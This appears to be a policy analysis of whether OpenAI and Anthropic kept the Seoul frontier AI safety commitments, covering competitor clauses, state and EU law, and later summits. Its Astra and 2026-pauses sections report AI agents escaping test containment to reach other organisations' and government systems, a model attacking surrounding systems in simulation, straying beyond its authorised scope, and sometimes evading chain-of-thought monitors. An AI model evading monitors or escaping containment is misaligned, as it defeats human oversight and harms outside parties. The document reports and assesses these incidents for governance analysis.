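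A critic can fairly object that "halt further development" means all development of the model. OpenAI's version was probably safer than carrying on as before but less strict than the rule's wording. A full halt might have stopped useful safety work, since OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the protected environments first. If that was the reason for the milder version, OpenAI could have written an exception for that work into its framework beforehand.

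OpenAI had also written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again "before reaching such a level with any model". It announced a rewrite two weeks before it classified Astra as Critical, but still made that decision under the old text. OpenAI did not clearly break its word, because it had stated an expectation rather than made a promise. But although it had defined the Critical capability level in advance, it worked out the matching safeguards under pressure, when it already had the model. In the Seoul commitments, the companies undertook to set out explicit processes for this situation.

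### Whether the remaining risk was low enough

Under paragraph IV, OpenAI could release Astra only if it assessed that the residual risk would stay below its threshold. OpenAI did make an assessment, and published much of the evidence:

- In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.
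- In a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.
- OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and added monitors that can stop the model while it is working.

Other evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Six days later, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

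Most of these results compare Astra with OpenAI's previous model, so they are better evidence of improvement than of acceptable risk. A model that misbehaves half as often can still be more dangerous if it can do much more damage each time. OpenAI did not publish a level of residual risk for Astra or a limit to compare it with. Outsiders can therefore confirm that OpenAI made the assessment paragraph IV requires, but not whether its conclusion was right.

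### Whether rivals affected the decision

OpenAI did not mention any competitor's model in its posts of 18 August, 1 September or 3 September. It explained its decisions by citing what Astra could do, what had gone wrong in its own research systems and how well its safeguards worked.

Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closest to mentioning rivals. At a press briefing reported by Business Today, he spoke of an urgent need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He treated rivals' progress as a reason to strengthen defences quickly. That could support giving defenders early access to Astra, but it is not an argument for weaker safeguards.

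OpenAI probably did consider rivals internally in some form, because under section 4.2 the Safety Advisory Group should have considered the baseline risk from other companies' models before recommending Astra's release. OpenAI does not explain in its posts what the group found or how much it mattered.

Astra was also a poor test of the competitor clause, because OpenAI may have had no opportunity to use it. OpenAI would have needed a rival with High or Critical cyber capability and weaker safeguards, and it named none. A company with the most dangerous model in an area has no competitor to cite. A much harder test would be if a competitor released a Critical model first and OpenAI had to decide how well to protect its own.

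The temptation would be real, since the safeguards burden both OpenAI and its customers. OpenAI estimated that its new internal monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If a rival offered a similar model without these interruptions, customers would have a reason to switch.

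### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work during 2026, amid a series of incidents in which their AI agents escaped environments meant to contain them during tests or training and reached other organisations' systems.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
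| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training and other tool-using work with its most capable models | From September, until it had more safeguards |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced |

OpenAI did not give exact dates for the two-week pause. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Greg Casar, OpenAI disclosed the incident around 21 July. If the pause began then, it ended in early August, before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, and would have been a response to the incident rather than the threshold. However, OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down in its 18 August post, and the longer hold on the largest training run clearly overlapped with the finding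 about Astra.

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found similar incidents. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic described its pause on 31 August in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The delay in noticing the incidents shows a limit on any promise to stop, since a company cannot respond to a danger it has not noticed.

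The Associated Press reported OpenAI's broader September pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra followed within days. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

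Of all these cases, GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to what the signatories promised at Seoul about deployment. Its developer found that the model did not meet the company's standards and gave up a planned release. The company did not make that decision conditional on what rivals did, although it had a clause that might have allowed it to. The record on development, the other half of the pledge, is more mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped particular kinds of work until they had better protection, but neither stopped developing advanced models altogether.

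The pauses are good evidence that a company can hold back while others compete with it, but weaker evidence that it would do so because of a promise. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it had strong reasons to act even without a pledge. A company would have fewer such reasons to pause a model that was dangerous in tests but had not yet harmed anyone.

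No company appears to have cited the Seoul commitments as a reason for any of these steps. OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework and internal standards. The commitments are hard to credit even indirectly, because OpenAI had already promised in 2023, five months before the summit, to stop work on "critical" models.

### Marginal risk in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most likely place to find a decision justified by marginal risk. According to thezvi, the August 2026 report covers both the absolute risk of Anthropic's models and the risk they add "given everyone else exists". It also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier company. So comparison with rivals is now a regular part of the company's analysis.

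Anthropic has not necessarily relied on its competitor clause. Its policy requires extra disclosure when it finds a high absolute risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because its own share is small. Anthropic has rated the risk from its models much lower, so it has had no need to argue that its rivals are worse. In its system card for Mythos 5, it rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low. By the time of Mythos 5.1, it had raised the rating to low because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

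Much therefore depends on whether the low ratings are sound. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI systems automating research, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, found significant problems with the argument's rigour and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

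METR criticised the evidence for the conclusion, which could still be true. Anthropic later wrote that METR's tests of Mythos 5 were consistent with its own view that the model remained well below its human engineers. But the review suggests a way to avoid the rules on marginal risk. If a company can rate its absolute risk as low on weak evidence, it never has to disclose a comparison with competitors or ask its board to approve it.

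Outside review could catch this. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of any Risk Report, but according to thezvi it did not request one for the August report. He wants the Trust to request one next time.

Anthropic's two duties to delay a highly capable model have probably not applied yet either. One way a model can qualify as highly capable is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff. On Anthropic's test of how far a model can substitute for its researchers, its most capable internal model scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The score does not correspond directly to the definition, but it suggests that the model did not yet meet it. Anthropic is keeping this model for internal use, and thezvi lists several possible reasons, including that it is specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release.

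Anthropic has also been accused of breaking a more ordinary rule in its policy. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that version 3.0 gave the company 30 days after certain internal deployments to publish a discussion of how a new model affected its latest Risk Report. The post also argues that an earlier release to a few outside customers may have counted as a public deployment, in which case the discussion would have been due immediately. Both points depend on how one reads the policy, which lets Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer settle questions of interpretation.

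### What American state laws require

Nobody can enforce the Seoul commitments themselves, but several laws now apply to the same companies and risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes that legislators increasingly treat safety frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. A law could require a company to follow either its own framework, whatever it contains, or a standard set by someone else.

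California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the company defines its thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The law does not prescribe where the thresholds lie or how good the safeguards must be. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

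California enforces a competitor clause along with everything else in a company's legal framework. If the framework requires identity checks for a dangerous model, the company breaks the law by dropping them because a rival has none, unless the framework contains a competitor clause and the company meets its conditions. A company without such a clause could add one later, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

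The law's definition of catastrophic risk bears on the dispute over baselines. It excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. A company can therefore argue that its model's dangerous advice falls outside the law if textbooks or websites give similar advice, but not if only a competitor's model does. The definition determines which risks the framework must address, but it does not set a level of protection.

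New York came closer to an independent standard. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could have broken that rule even while fully following its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

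### Separate documents for legal compliance

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a second framework for legal purposes, which complicates the position of their competitor clauses. OpenAI's second framework is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but section 4.3 is in its Preparedness Framework.

This arrangement benefits the public because the *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no competitor clause, so OpenAI could not cite section 4.3 to excuse breaking it. That document defines the highest of its three cybersecurity levels the same way as the Critical threshold, so Astra also had to pass the document's test of acceptable residual risk before release.

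The better promises, the halt rule and the three conditions on using section 4.3, may have no legal force because they are in the Preparedness Framework rather than OpenAI's published legal framework. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards without announcing the change, it would break the Preparedness Framework but not necessarily California's rule that a company comply with its published legal framework. The state could still try to act under the law's ban on materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

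The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers less of development than the Seoul pledge, which applies to the development of any model whose risks are too high. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has deployed externally. It applies the process to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 under both that framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy. The commitments about competitors are in the policy, so the same division presumably applies. The alleged failure to publish a risk discussion of Mythos on time would then be a matter for Anthropic and its critics more than for the attorney general.

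### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments than either state law is. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. The company still defines its own levels of risk, but must justify them to the European Commission's AI Office.

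The code also lets a company do less assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment under the code or have been on the market before the code appeared. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

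A careless rival's model would fail this test, because the company would seldom know enough about it and would have good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The comparison in the code therefore works in the opposite direction from a competitor clause, since it saves a company effort only if the company shows that its model resembles a safe one.

OpenAI uses the comparison mainly to decide whether its model reports need updating. It considers this every six months for each of its most capable models, and does not consider an update necessary for a model that is similarly safe or safer. It also promises to write a corrective plan if its yearly review finds that it has not followed its framework under the code.

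The code lets a company propose its own definition of acceptable risk, so a company could still try to take rivals into account in that definition. Unlike under the Seoul commitments, someone else can reject the proposal. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires even companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If OpenAI used section 4.3 to drop protections for European users, it would have to persuade the Commission that the risk from its own model was still acceptable.

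### Governments and later summits

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, but neither appears to have published a judgement on whether any company has kept the pledge. The British government's page lists the companies that signed but does not assess them.

Some British politicians have gone further than their government. In August 2025, TIME reported, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. The complaint was about the transparency promises, not the pledge to halt or a competitor clause. This letter and Rep. Casar's letter to Anthropic could embarrass the companies but carried no penalty.

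South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks. These duties are separate from the Seoul pledge, which the act does not turn into law.

Later summits did not renew the pledge. In the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025, governments praised the earlier summits but said only that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Britain, which had helped write those commitments, declined to sign the declaration, as did the United States. At the New Delhi summit a year later, leading AI companies made new voluntary commitments about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. None dealt with thresholds or halting development.

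The most recent joint promise is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and all six had also agreed to the Seoul commitments. The accord is also voluntary, and its reported terms do not include a duty to halt. An outside auditor could still check whether a company had followed its own framework, including any conditions on its competitor clause, which would fill part of the gap left at Seoul.
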